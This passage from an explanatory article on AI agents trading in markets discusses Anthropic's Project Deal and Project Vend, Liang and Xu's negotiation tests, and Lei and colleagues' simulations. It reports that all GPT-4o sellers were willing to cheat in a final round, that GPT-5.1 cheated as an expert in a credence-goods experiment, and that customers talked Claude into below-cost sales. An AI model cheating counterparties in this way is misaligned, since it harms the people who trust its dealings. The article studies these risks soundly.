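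The owners didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the Opus agents' deals at 4.05 on average and the Haiku agents' at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some participants had asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. Sellers with aggressive agents got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices, and these sellers were no more or less likely to sell. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less either. Anthropic's researchers don't think the agents ignored the instructions, since one agent haggled as a cowboy down on his luck, as instructed.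 However, participants had asked for toughness, which is different from suspicion, and the sellers in this market had little reason to lie.

Some of the agents' mistakes had nothing to do with their beliefs about counterparties. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, after an interview of less than ten minutes. A list of his belongings would have prevented this.

In an earlier trial, Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, and customers talked it into bad deals. The problem was credulity, and selling an item below cost is a certain loss at the moment of sale. A rule that blocks such sales, like the profit checks Liang and Xu recommend for weaker negotiators, would prevent these losses.

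How well capability protects an agent depends on its opponent. Among OpenAI's models, Liang and Xu found that replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent, in line with Project Deal. They did not find the same reliable advantage when models from different companies traded with each other.

### From invented goods to money at stake

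Researchers use simulated markets partly for safety. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, which introduces the company's simulation, argues that nobody can safely study manipulation and consumer welfare in live markets. But a simulation's rules can determine the result in advance. In Lei and colleagues' market, the ten buyers had 600 dollars to spend in each round on goods that cost at most 270. Sellers with bad ratings still sold everything, so the ratings could not reduce their sales. A market with scarce buyers would be a fairer test of reputation.

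Some of the patterns also appear outside these simulations. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in which sellers received 44 per cent more negative feedback shortly before leaving the site. This is consistent with the simulations, where all the GPT-4o sellers were willing to cheat in a final round. Lei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mehta and colleagues (2025) with LLM sellers and human buyers, in which guarantees reduced cheating, as they did between LLM agents. The sizes of the effects carry over much less reliably. In the credence-goods experiment, human experts cheated less often than GPT-5.1 and responded more to being recognised, so an owner could not have predicted the behaviour of one from that of the other.

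Project Deal used real goods, which brings it closer to an ordinary market, but its participants were coworkers who had volunteered and would meet to hand over the goods. The company notes that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. A stranger who made a living by exploiting other people's agents would have more reason to look for a weak one, and could deal with it many times. The average loss of 2 or 3 dollars per item to a friendly counterparty therefore probably underestimates what a hostile one could take.

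However, companies rarely give an agent as much freedom as these trials did. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses negotiation agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Commercial purchasing systems can include cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off, which Liang and Xu left out of their tests to measure the models alone. These checks would catch a purchase above the market price, but not an expert who gives every customer the cheap treatment, because each bill looks normal.

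The models in these market trials date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be harder to fool, but their counterparties will probably be newer too.
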